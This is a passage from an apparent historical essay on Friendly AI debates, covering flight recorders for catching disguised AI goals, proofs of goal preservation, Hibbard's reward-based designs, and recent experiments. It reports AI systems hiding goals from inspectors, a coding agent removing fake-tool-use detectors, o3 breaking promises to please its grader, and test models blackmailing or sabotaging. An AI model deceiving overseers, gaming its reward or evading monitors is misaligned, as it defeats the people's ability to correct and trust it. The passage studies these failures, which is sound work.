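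The recording would have to include every sensor reading and keystroke, timed to the nearest tick of the processor's clock, along with every change programmers made to the source code and the exact hardware configuration. The recorder would use storage that nobody could erase or overwrite, and it would tap the incoming data before it reached anything the AI controlled.

Yudkowsky saw two uses for the recorder. The programmers could replay the whole record to confirm that nothing except the inputs on file had ever influenced the AI, not even a stray particle of radiation that flipped one bit of memory. More importantly, the recorder would give people unlimited time to catch a hidden thought. Without it, an AI that had disguised its goals could improve the disguise whenever the programmers improved their tools, but the recorder would keep the old disguise on file. A thought that the AI hid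 in 2005 would have to escape detection by every tool invented by 2015, and so would the brief moment just before, when the AI decided to hide it.

This works only if the recorder is running before the AI, or any earlier AI that might have passed something on to it, can first read its own source code. The programmers would also have to write all their analysis tools by hand, because a rogue AI could have sabotaged any tool it had touched. Yudkowsky expected this to be extremely onerous, since a seed AI is supposed to help with the programming.

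Replaying the full record would also take as much computing as the AI has used in its entire existence. If the project also saves a complete snapshot of the AI every week, it can reach any moment by replaying at most a week of the record. Saving only the snapshots would take far fewer resources. They might miss the moment when the AI decided to hide something, but the AI's disguise would still have to survive examination by later tools.

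Yudkowsky concluded that only very large, well-funded projects could afford a flight recorder, and that the Institute would not start out as one. He also thought a flight recorder would do far more to relieve anxiety than to reduce risk, and that it would appeal most to developers who saw the AI as an adversary.

His own forecast is another reason for doubt, which he did not discuss there. If a hard takeoff takes weeks or hours, a tool that exposes the deception ten years later is useless. The recorder is valuable mainly in the slow scenario Goertzel expected.

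A record of changes also preserves evidence without explaining it. When Zhang and colleagues reported that their coding agent 114 had removed the markers meant to detect faked tool use, they could point to the lines it had changed, because the agent had rewritten ordinary code. Developers of neural networks also save snapshots during training, and they have every number in the finished network. That is much of what Yudkowsky wanted to record, but a list of billions of numbers doesn't show what the network's goals are.

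### The proof ideal

By 2004 Yudkowsky had a more demanding standard. One of his three requirements for Friendly AI was to maintain "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". An invariant is something that stays the same while other things change. In a program that moves money between accounts, for example, the total can be an invariant. If the programmer proves that every transfer takes from one account exactly what it adds to another, they know the total will be unchanged after a million transfers without checking any of them.

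A proof about a seed AI would have the same form. Its designers would show that the first version has a certain goal, and that any version with that goal preserves it when rewriting itself. The goal would then survive any number of rewrites. Directed evolution gives no such guarantee, and he included it in a list of ways to wipe out the human species. The list also includes an AI that preserves its goal perfectly but whose designers did not understand the goal they had chosen.

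In his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) took computer chip design as his model. A manufacturer can't send out a patch for a faulty chip, so engineers prove parts of the design correct before building the chip, which in his example had 155 million transistors. People can't check such a proof by reading it. A reader who misjudged one step in a million would make about 10,000 mistakes in a proof of ten billion steps. A simple program can check a long proof as reliably as a short one. But the theorem-proving programs of 2006 couldn't find such proofs alone, because the number of possible steps grows too quickly. The engineers therefore chose the intermediate steps, and the machine worked out and checked the details. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI rewriting its own code could combine both abilities, inventing large designs as a human does and verifying them as a machine does.

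### What the proof would cover

Yudkowsky wanted to prove that an AI tries to maximize a given goal function according to its beliefs, and that it preserves this whole property when it modifies itself. The proof would cover only what happens inside a processor, where events are highly predictable. He explained this in a comment that Goertzel reprinted in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), a page of posts from Goertzel's blog. The comment rejected the common reading of "provably Friendly AI" as a proof that an AI would do good.

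| Question | Would the proof settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the AI pursue the stated goal, given what it believes? | Yes |
| Will its later versions pursue the same goal? | Yes |
| Are its beliefs about the world true? | No |
| Does the stated goal describe what is good for people? | No |
| Does the hardware work as the proof assumes? | No |
| Will the outcome be good? | No |

Goertzel called the property in the first two rows internal Friendliness, and distinguished it from physical Friendliness, which concerns what the AI does to the world. He jokingly illustrated the difference with aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000. An AI on such a planet could be correctly proven internally Friendly and still get everyone killed. An ordinary false belief about a drug or a dam would also make an internally Friendly AI physically harmful.

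The narrower theorem would still be useful because it would remove the danger of errors building up over thousands of rewrites, which worried Yudkowsky most after 2002. The obstacle he later found in Löb's theorem arises even for this narrower version.

Even a finished proof would leave room for doubt. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, points out that a Friendliness proof may be wrong, and that any working AI would have to differ greatly from the idealized mathematics it started from. A proof-checking program can catch most mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't verify that the AI people built matches the one in the theorem.

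### Defining Friendliness before proving it

Goertzel repeatedly objected that a proof requires exactly defined terms and that Friendliness has no exact definition. In a passage quoted in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he called the goal "rather nebulous and difficult to pin down" and doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, described three obstacles to such a proof. It would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, although moral philosophers have long failed to formalize human morality. And if the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would need a formal description of them, but physics has no complete and consistent theory.

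Yudkowsky's restricted theorem avoids part of this problem. Proving that an AI keeps its goal requires an exact statement of that goal, but not a proof that the goal is good. The bank's programmer can prove that the total stays constant without knowing whether the money is in the right accounts. The proof also doesn't require a description of the physical world, because the theorem is about what the AI tries to do. Goertzel's point still fully applies to the step from "the AI will keep this goal" to "the AI will be Friendly". Nobody can prove that step without a definition of Friendliness, and a wrong definition would make the proof misleading.

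By March 2010 Goertzel had come to think that preserving an AI's goals was the easier half of the problem, at least if some parts of the AI stayed fixed. He sketched a design in which a component outside the AI, the GoalEvaluator, scores possible futures. Inside the AI, one program searches for better versions of the AI's operating program and another predicts the results of each. A fixed program then installs the version with the best expected score. Because the AI's goal includes keeping this arrangement, Goertzel thought somebody could very likely prove that the AI would keep it, provided the GoalEvaluator worked and nobody tampered with the hardware. He called this conjecture the "Chinese Parent Theorem", after a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needed a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about its original goals.

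He started a proof but did not finish it, and he admitted that the design moves most of the difficulty into the GoalEvaluator. That component has to judge futures nobody has seen and update the goals as the world changes while preserving their spirit, which he called "a very subjective thing". He now thought this was the really hard problem. Yudkowsky had ranked the problems in much the same way in 2004.

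### Legg's unprovability argument

Shane Legg attacked the proof ideal directly in two blog posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" on 9 September 2006 and "Unprovability of friendly AI" six days later. A reader's comment beneath *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a later blog post by another sceptic, gives the core of his reasoning. Filled out a little, it runs:

1. A Friendly AI has to do people a great deal of good, which takes great ability.
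2. Anyone who proved that an AI was Friendly would therefore also have proved that it was powerful.
3. For reasons related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove that a sufficiently powerful AI is powerful.
4. Therefore nobody can prove that such an AI is Friendly.

A similar theorem in Legg's doctoral thesis, about programs that learn to predict sequences of numbers, makes the third step seem less strange. A program that can learn to predict every computable sequence up to a high level of complexity must be complex itself. Such programs exist, but past a certain level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove that any particular program is one of them. The blog post treats this theorem as sound and separate from the 2006 sketch, which it says turned out not to be solid.

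In a passage that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, Legg accepted that it was also hard to prove that nobody can prove friendliness. He considered the question open for "arbitrarily powerful AIs" but suspected that nobody could prove them friendly, and he challenged his readers to start by producing a completely formal definition of "friendly".

The sketch fails at its second step. A proof that an AI is trying to help need not show that it will succeed, just as a patient can be sure of a doctor's good intentions without knowing how skilled she is. The comment suggests looking for theorems of the form "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe", which assume the power. Yudkowsky's restricted theorem is close to this. Such a theorem offers no protection against a well-meaning AI that blunders.

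Other people have tried to support Legg's conclusion with Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. Under this theorem, no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program could run a second program and do something forbidden if the second one ever stops. Deciding whether the first program is safe would then require deciding whether the second one stops, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do this in every case.

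But a builder doesn't have to judge every possible program. A program that only prints 7 will never print 8. Software engineers use analysis tools that can return one of three answers: "safe" with a proof, "unsafe" with an example, or "unsure". A seed AI that got "unsure" about a proposed rewrite could discard it and try another. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes that Rice's theorem settles such questions in general for traits like being moral or contained.

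In *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, posted to SL4 in October 2009, Powell (2009) gave a different reply, citing a proof that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, and if it returns to an earlier one, it will repeat itself forever. This is true but of little practical help, because even a 300-bit memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could go through them all.

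*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives another reason why finite hardware does not avoid this problem. A theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out a general method that works for finite hardware of every size, which matters for a seed AI because it might keep adding hardware to itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably all at once. A builder who gives up completeness can still look for a design that the method approves, but must accept that it will reject many safe ones.

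That freedom may limit what the AI can do. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and an AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability. Under these definitions, no system can be all three. A trick question illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a program asks the system whether the program will run forever, stops if the answer is yes, and otherwise never stops. Either answer would be false, so a safe system has to stay silent. A human who trusts the system can work out that it will stay silent and that the program will therefore run forever, which solves a problem that the system cannot. An AI that declined only such questions would still be very useful, and the paper notes that real projects can adopt less strict definitions.

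Legg's sketch did not show that provable Friendliness is impossible, and the later theorems don't rule it out for a system deliberately designed to be provable. But twenty years later, nobody has met his challenge to produce a formal definition of "friendly" that a proof could use.

### Reading a trained network

In 2006, Yudkowsky complained that neural networks are opaque. His complaint concerned the demand that goals be readable, and the other two demands partly depend on that one. Researchers in a field called interpretability now try to work out what happens inside such networks.

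Researchers can now read some of a language model's internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal pattern that stood for Texas, followed by the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the pattern to identify the state. They also found that the model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it did this, it incorrectly described the method taught in school. The technique gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

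An experiment on goals came closer to what CFAI described. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using interpretability tools, questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is evidence that inspection reveals hidden goals better than conversation alone. But the teams knew that there was something to find, and finding one planted objective doesn't let anyone certify that a model has no others.

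Interpretability research has weakened the claim that neural networks can't be read, but it hasn't made them readable in the way Yudkowsky's designers expected their systems to be. Those designers expected to look up a goal where they had put it, whereas interpretability researchers have to discover which patterns matter in a network that nobody designed to keep its goals in one place.

### Machine-checked proofs of software

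Engineers can also prove properties of ordinary software, but the work has been slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make such proofs take far less work. Language models make things up, but this hardly matters when they write proofs, because a small checking program rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. Yudkowsky admired the same arrangement in chip design, except that a machine now also chooses the intermediate steps.

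If Kleppmann is right, AI will supply the inventiveness that Yudkowsky hoped for. But a proof of memory safety, a common aim in software verification, is very different from a proof about a mind's goals. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. That definition is exact and the same for every program in a given language, and it refers only to events inside the computer. The prover can show that each instruction in the code meets it.

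"This AI wants to help people" has none of these advantages. It has no agreed definition, and it refers to people, who are outside the computer. In a trained network, it describes the effect of the billions of numbers that the program loads, not the code itself. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and an engineer could in principle prove that it never misuses memory, but the same program would run a helpful model or a harmful one. Kleppmann expects the difficulty in ordinary software to move from writing proofs to specifying exactly what the program should do, which was the difficult part for goals from the start.

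Generality makes verification harder. *Groundwork for AI Safety Engineering* (2014), from MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, quotes a 2010 US Air Force report which found that only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified, because suitable verification methods were lacking. MIRI added that an AI acting on its own in arbitrary domains looks particularly hard to verify. Unlike an autopilot, whose designers can list the conditions it will meet, an AGI is supposed to cope with conditions that nobody listed.

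### Proofs about the world around the AI

The idea of proving an AI safe has returned in a form that depends less on the AI's goals. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof may be the only guaranteed way to control a superintelligence, since no AI can do what is provably impossible. They propose using AI and interpretability tools to extract the knowledge and algorithms a network has learned, then having machines rewrite these as code with proofs. A related essay, *Provably Safe AI*, extends the approach to hardware and to social mechanisms such as money, contracts and voting. If a chip provably won't run unapproved code, that should hold whatever the AI's goals are.

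Extracting an algorithm from a network would avoid the opacity Yudkowsky complained of, because people would run the readable version instead of the network. Interpretability research is still far from doing this for a whole language model. The plan looks more practical for the surrounding systems, since it requires specifications of locks and contracts rather than a definition of Friendliness.

Tegmark and Omohundro also make an abstract argument for insisting on proof, based on Gödel's completeness theorem. Any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. If a system has no safety proof, the axioms allow some situation in which it fails, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. But axioms that describe the world loosely also allow failures that could never happen, so a missing proof may show only that the axioms need to be better.

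The opposite error is more dangerous. Goertzel pointed out in 2010 that a physicist in the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible from the physics of the time. A proof about a chip or a lock depends on similar assumptions about how matter behaves. An AI that understood physics better than its makers could break the lock without contradicting the theorem, because the theorem's assumptions about physics would be slightly wrong.

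## Whether values could be learned from reward and teaching instead

In June 2006, Bill Hibbard wrote that he didn't think a proof of perpetual friendliness was possible, and that making an AI "more likely" to be friendly was about the best anyone could do. He also doubted that people could make a mind intelligent by writing down its goals and having it reason from them. He believed that brains work by learning from reward and that an intelligent machine would have to do the same, so he thought the way to make it safe was to choose what it found rewarding.

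### Emotions instead of laws

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Over many attempts, it changes its behavior to collect more reward.

Hibbard published his proposal in a computer graphics journal in 2001, and Yudkowsky later reproduced its central paragraph in an email. It offered emotions as a replacement for laws such as the ones Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, which Hibbard thought hopelessly ambiguous. The plan had three steps:

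1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. Wire the result into a more intelligent machine as its innate emotions, so that human happiness rewards it and human unhappiness punishes it.
3. Have that machine learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors use learning programs to predict prices, and let the predictions guide it too.

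Hibbard called the resulting emotion "unconditional love for all humans". He did not want a machine with human emotions, because he thought humans mostly value themselves. In October 2002 he told SL4 that building one would be suicidal.

Hibbard put great weight on the temporal credit assignment problem. A chess player may lose on move 60 because of a blunder on move 20, and the loss alone doesn't show which move to blame. Hibbard argued that any effective solution needs a model of the world, so that the learner can imagine what each action would lead to. On his account, planning and reasoning develop because a reward learner needs them. This view shaped nearly all his later replies. When someone described a reward-driven machine doing something stupid, he answered that an intelligent one would see further ahead.

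### December 2002: the frozen goal

Yudkowsky first objected that a simple reward system "would almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. The AI would use its current goals to judge any change to its program. The reward machinery exists to alter those goals, so the AI would judge it purely harmful and delete it. On 12 December Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky seemed to be imagining a learner with no model of the future. Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed such a model all along, and that the system still "flash-freezes itself the moment it becomes capable of self-modification."

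Whether he was right depends on what the rewards have taught the AI to want. Suppose a household AI is rewarded when a family smiles, and bringing cake has always made them smile. If training has given it the goal of bringing cake, it can foresee that cake will stop earning smiles once a doctor puts the family on a diet, and that the reward system will then weaken its goal. So it disables the system and keeps bringing cake. If it instead wants the family to be happy, and cake is only its best guess at how to make them happy, it has good reason to keep learning.

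Hibbard assumed the second case. He wrote the next day that the system would predict how each change affected its values and refuse the harmful ones, which would leave it "locked into serving human happiness". He added that no mind could do without reinforcement learning until it could predict the universe perfectly. He also asked whether any sane mother would modify her brain so that she no longer loved her children. Yudkowsky later made the same argument, using the example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. Hibbard noted that Goertzel had raised "exactly the opposite objection", that an AI's values would drift.

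Yudkowsky and Hibbard agreed that a capable AI would protect whatever values it had. Yudkowsky's harder question was how the design would recover if its programmers had made a philosophical mistake, such as wrongly assuming that happiness was what people wanted. Hibbard replied that getting what he wants makes him happy. He called recovery from error a major issue for any design, and said people should approach the most dangerous stage slowly and carefully. His design could follow people's changing tastes, because the reward depended on what made them happy at the time. But it had no evident way to detect that happiness was the wrong thing to reward, or that the machine was measuring it badly.

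Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about where morality comes from. Yudkowsky thought humans became capable of real altruism partly because their ancestors spent so long arguing about one another's motives. He thought no reward system would reproduce that capacity by itself, so programmers would have to transfer the complexity behind it directly. Hibbard expected an AI rewarded for human happiness to develop its ethics by dealing with people.

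### May 2003: drugs and mannequins

Hibbard's critique of the Institute's Guidelines complained about undefined words and argued that the Institute's model of intelligence was inadequate. The model relied on Bayesian reasoning, which Hibbard thought had to grow out of learning from experience. Yudkowsky replied the next day that, on the contrary, reinforcement emerged from Bayesian reasoning. But he conceded that CFAI was "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that no theory of Friendly AI was finished until it specified how to teach the AI. Until then, he thought, a young AI should stay out of the real world.

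A list member named Durant worried that an AI following Hibbard's rule to the letter would invade everyone's body with tiny robots to keep them blissful. On 16 May Hibbard replied that drugs make people happy only in the short term, and that an intelligent AI would learn this. He wanted to start with simple measures of happiness and let the AI elaborate them, just as a baby's love for its mother begins with warmth, milk and smiles. Durant preferred an AI that understood why its values were good. Hibbard pointed out that an AI can judge values only by using other values, so somebody has to choose the first ones. He was right, and Yudkowsky's own design also needed some correct content at the start.

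Yudkowsky made the best-known objection on 29 May. Hibbard's measure was happiness in faces, voices and body language, as human experts had taught the AI to recognize it. Yudkowsky argued that a euphoric drug would satisfy this measure, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". While the AI was too weak to replace people, it would have to please them, so the design would appear to work.

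Hibbard replied the next day that an intelligent mind would come to associate happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He said that he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that his model of the world never suggested drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Yudkowsky said he would ban Hibbard's design if he were inclined to pass regulations. Hibbard responded that banning reinforcement learning would "ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

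Hibbard's example of his wife undermines his argument. He would reject the tape recorder because he loves her and not merely the sound. A man who cared only about the sound could understand the difference perfectly and still be content with the recording. Likewise, suppose an AI's reward is one point for each smiling face its recognizer detects. A happy town of 10,000 people scores 10,000, but the same materials might make a billion smiling mannequins. An AI with an excellent model of the townspeople would know they would hate to be replaced, but its reward would give their objection no weight. A better model of the world helps only if the reward already depends on the people themselves.

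Hibbard's one strong counterargument was that the same objection applies to any definition of value concrete enough for a machine to use. Yudkowsky had answered this in CFAI by proposing an AI that would treat every definition as a fallible description of something else, but nobody had built one.

### June 2006: tanks and smiley faces

The quarrel resumed when Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 paragraph in his draft chapter on global risk. He compared it with a story about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the researchers' photographs correctly, but it had learned to recognize the weather, because the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. The story may be a legend, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a documented case of the same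 kind, in which a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

The chapter asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's emotions would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the kind of network the Army had used, that a superintelligence would not be fooled by something any human could see through, and that he had since changed his design.

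On 12 June Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone wants. Any program can detect that a photograph of a smiling woman and a drawing of a smiley face are different pictures. Whether it counts both as smiles is another matter. In his example, an AI learns from 15 labeled pictures, with three human smiles marked as good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad. It later meets 18 new pictures, including two human smiles, three smiley faces and several galaxies. Two rules fit the first set perfectly:

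| Rule the AI might have learned | First 15 pictures | The three smiley faces |
|---|---|---|
| "A smiling human is good" | All correct | Bad |
| "Anything shaped like a smile is good" | All correct | Good |

The new pictures have no labels, so studying them more closely doesn't show which rule the programmers meant. Logically, there are 262,144 ways to sort the 18 pictures into two groups, and the first 15 labels exclude none of them. The choice of rule therefore depends on the learner's built-in bias toward some rules over others. For this reason, Yudkowsky thought that a network the size of a planet would have failed just as the Army's did. Six days earlier, he had made the related point that "The AI *is* the code," so nobody hands the AI its code to look over and return if the code is wrong.

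In a 2004 paper, Hibbard revised his design to have two sets of learning processes. The first keeps learning to recognize humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. The second learns how to act and is rewarded for human happiness, as recognized by the first. Hibbard argued that humans agree on most classifications, which is how they understand one another, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn their consensus, including that a smiley face isn't a human. He thought it inconsistent to imagine a machine that was intelligent enough to rule the world but could not learn this.

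Yudkowsky saw no important difference between Hibbard's revised proposal and the original. Tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could replace human agreement, just as smiley faces could replace smiles. But the revision does improve on the original in one respect, because people could show a young AI a smiley face, tell it that this is not a person, and repeat the lesson whenever it made a similar mistake. This teaching would miss any cases that nobody thought to show the AI before it became powerful. If it then counted its own creations as human, their agreement would reinforce the error and outweigh the disapproval of billions of people. Hibbard's plan is therefore much more plausible if AI develops slowly than in a hard takeoff.

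Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to criticize a version with better arithmetic. In this version, the AI would average people's happiness rather than add it up, so that it had no reason to create more people just to raise the total, and it would count a dead person as maximally unhappy. Suppose three people score 8, 7 and 2 out of 10, for an average of 5.7. Killing the unhappy one would raise the survivors' average to 7.5, but counting the dead person as 0 lowers the average to 5. Yudkowsky called such refinements "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". They do repair real faults, but only ones that somebody has already noticed.

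By then neither man fully defended what he had published in 2001. Hibbard repudiated hard-wired recognition and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his old paper. Yudkowsky accepted that CFAI was "a legitimate example of what not to do". He still agreed with some of its criticisms of other methods, but he couldn't think offhand of a positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a derivation that was already standard.

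### Goertzel's mixture of wiring and teaching

In his 2002 essay on AI morality, Goertzel ranked abstract values above kindness to humans and described how Novamente would acquire those values. Part of the program, called the PleasureNode, roughly corresponded to the brain's pleasure signals. The system's simplest goal was to keep this node satisfied, and it would form more complicated goals as it learned what satisfied the node in the long run. Goertzel wired the node to respond directly to the abstract values, such as the creation of new patterns.

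Human happiness was harder because a young Novamente would have no concept of it. Goertzel considered waiting until the system had formed one and then connecting it to the PleasureNode by hand. He thought this would probably fail because the concept would be spread across many nodes and links, the operation might distort it, and the system might undo the connection when it next rewrote itself.

Goertzel preferred to let human teachers directly increase the system's pleasure when it was in the company of living things and happy people. He thought friendliness towards humans was worth teaching this way, but as one value among several, and he would give at least as much attention to teaching that life and the happiness of all intelligent beings are valuable. The plan required cameras and microphones good enough for the AI to read people's emotions. Novamente had no such equipment, and he had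 put off that work for at least a couple of years.

Goertzel's team offered rare practical evidence from its experiments. The team found that its early prototypes needed a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy, because a program must avoid using up all its memory long before it can work out that doing so would be bad for other beings. Yudkowsky held that self-preservation should be only a subgoal of Friendliness, which requires reasoning that an infant AI can't do. Goertzel allowed that the built-in goal might be removable later.

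Goertzel's teaching method has the same problem as the smile pictures. "Happy people are good" and "whatever makes my teachers send pleasure is good" predict the same rewards as long as the teachers behave as planned. Goertzel gave no guarantee that the system would learn the first lesson, or that it would keep any of its values once it was far more intelligent than humans.

### What later models learned from reward

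Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, often with an automated grader that scores each answer. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows their intentions and one that pursues the score behave identically. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to distinguish the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and news reports. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded with what the leadership demanded.

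The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. They gave both versions a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
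|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style across 14 sets of tasks. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste over that of users or developers, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In another test, a model that had learned to cheat on its programming tests shifted its style toward the grader's taste by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before. A second model's shift rose from 2 points to only 15.

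These results count against Hibbard's claim that such a failure would be a failure of intelligence. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, worked out that the grader would fail an honest answer, and broke its promise. It understood what people wanted and did something else, as Yudkowsky had said a reward-trained AI might. Hibbard could fairly reply that nobody had rewarded o3 for making people happy, but a model that pursues the score could do so whatever the score measures. The evidence that this tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the team had to adjust its documents many times to get reliable results.

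None of these models could rewrite its own training process, so the experiment does not test Yudkowsky's claim that a reward-driven AI would freeze its goals. It does suggest that an AI that wants reward would not want to delete the reward machinery and might try to take control of it instead, an outcome neither man considered in their December 2002 exchange.

### What later models learned from teaching

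*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence for teaching an AI its values. The researchers, working at Anthropic, used tests that tempt its Claude models to misbehave in fictional situations, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

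In the most efficient lessons, which were less like the tests, a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of temptations, reducing the rate to about 1%. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. In separate experiments, training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

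This supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI should learn the reasons behind moral judgments as well as the judgments. It also favors Hibbard and Goertzel, because the network learned from examples without the goal system CFAI described. Anthropic also used a preference model, a network trained to score answers by how desirable they are, which is roughly the job Hibbard's 2004 design gave its recognizer of human happiness. Choosing the training examples by these scores gave even worse results than the first method, which is less favorable to Hibbard's design. The researchers think the scores were a poor guide to proper conduct in situations of this kind.

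Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards, and they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not test. A model that scores well may be behaving well because it expects approval. The improvement also doesn't show what a superintelligence would do, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic about how widely such lessons generalize. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was giving a judgment in a statement of research plans, not reporting a new experiment, but it fits Yudkowsky's warning that an AI can learn a different rule from the one its teachers intended.

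Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team has put more effort into monitoring what happens inside the network. Hibbard's revised design relies on people to notice when an AI has misunderstood them, which will be harder if it can reach conclusions without writing out its reasoning.

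## Whether lack of a guarantee was a reason not to build

Nobody in these debates could guarantee that a powerful AI would be benign, whether people designed its goals, evolved them or taught them. Yudkowsky came to believe that builders should therefore wait, while Goertzel kept building.

People build bridges and sell medicines without guarantees, so the lack of one doesn't by itself justify stopping. The argument for stopping also needs four premises:

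- A hard takeoff is likely enough to take seriously.
- Most goals that nobody planned would be disastrous for people.
- The builders won't get a second try.
- A safer method can arrive before somebody else builds a dangerous AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 50% chance of improving too fast to control, an 80% chance that its unplanned goals would be disastrous, and a 90% chance that people would fail to recover from such a disaster. Building it then carries a 36% risk of catastrophe. Waiting for a better design is safer if it carries a 10% risk, but building is safer if rivals would go ahead anyway and waiting carries a 50% risk. Someone who puts the three chances at 10%, 30% and 50% gets a 1.5% risk from building, and may see no reason to wait.

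### From comparing risks to refusing them

In 2001, Yudkowsky was against waiting. He wrote in CFAI that nobody could eliminate the risk of creating a greater-than-human mind, and he wanted people to choose the smallest risk available. He feared that people who found every risk of extinction equally unacceptable might reject a plan with a definite 20% risk in favor of one with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk, even though the second plan's total risk is 85.5%.

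He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was soon after computers became powerful enough. He reasoned that more computing power would make AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly, so delay would let less able people build one. He also thought a trustworthy AI would do more to protect people from nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would to protect them from AI. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one.

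In late 2002, Yudkowsky replaced this reasoning with a stricter rule that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realizing that "I was not being graded on a curve", meaning that even the best project in the world could still kill everyone. He also thought that other AI builders took the risk of a rival beating them far more seriously than the risk of making a fatal mistake themselves.

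He was right that being more careful than its rivals doesn't make a project safe. But someone deciding whether to stop still has to consider what the rivals will do, because their mistake would be just as fatal. Shane Legg apparently made this objection in a comment below the essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that insisted on doing the safety work first was unlikely to win. Another commenter answered that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both points can be true, and if they are, waiting and racing are both unsafe.

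### Assumptions for designers and for forecasters

CFAI's "conservative" assumptions made the danger look greater than an ordinary forecast would. Yudkowsky pointed out that caution means different things to different people. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income cautiously assumes half the expected traffic, whereas its engineer prepares for far more than anyone expects. He applied the engineer's kind of caution to AI:

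| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the AI improve? | Over months or years | Within weeks or hours |
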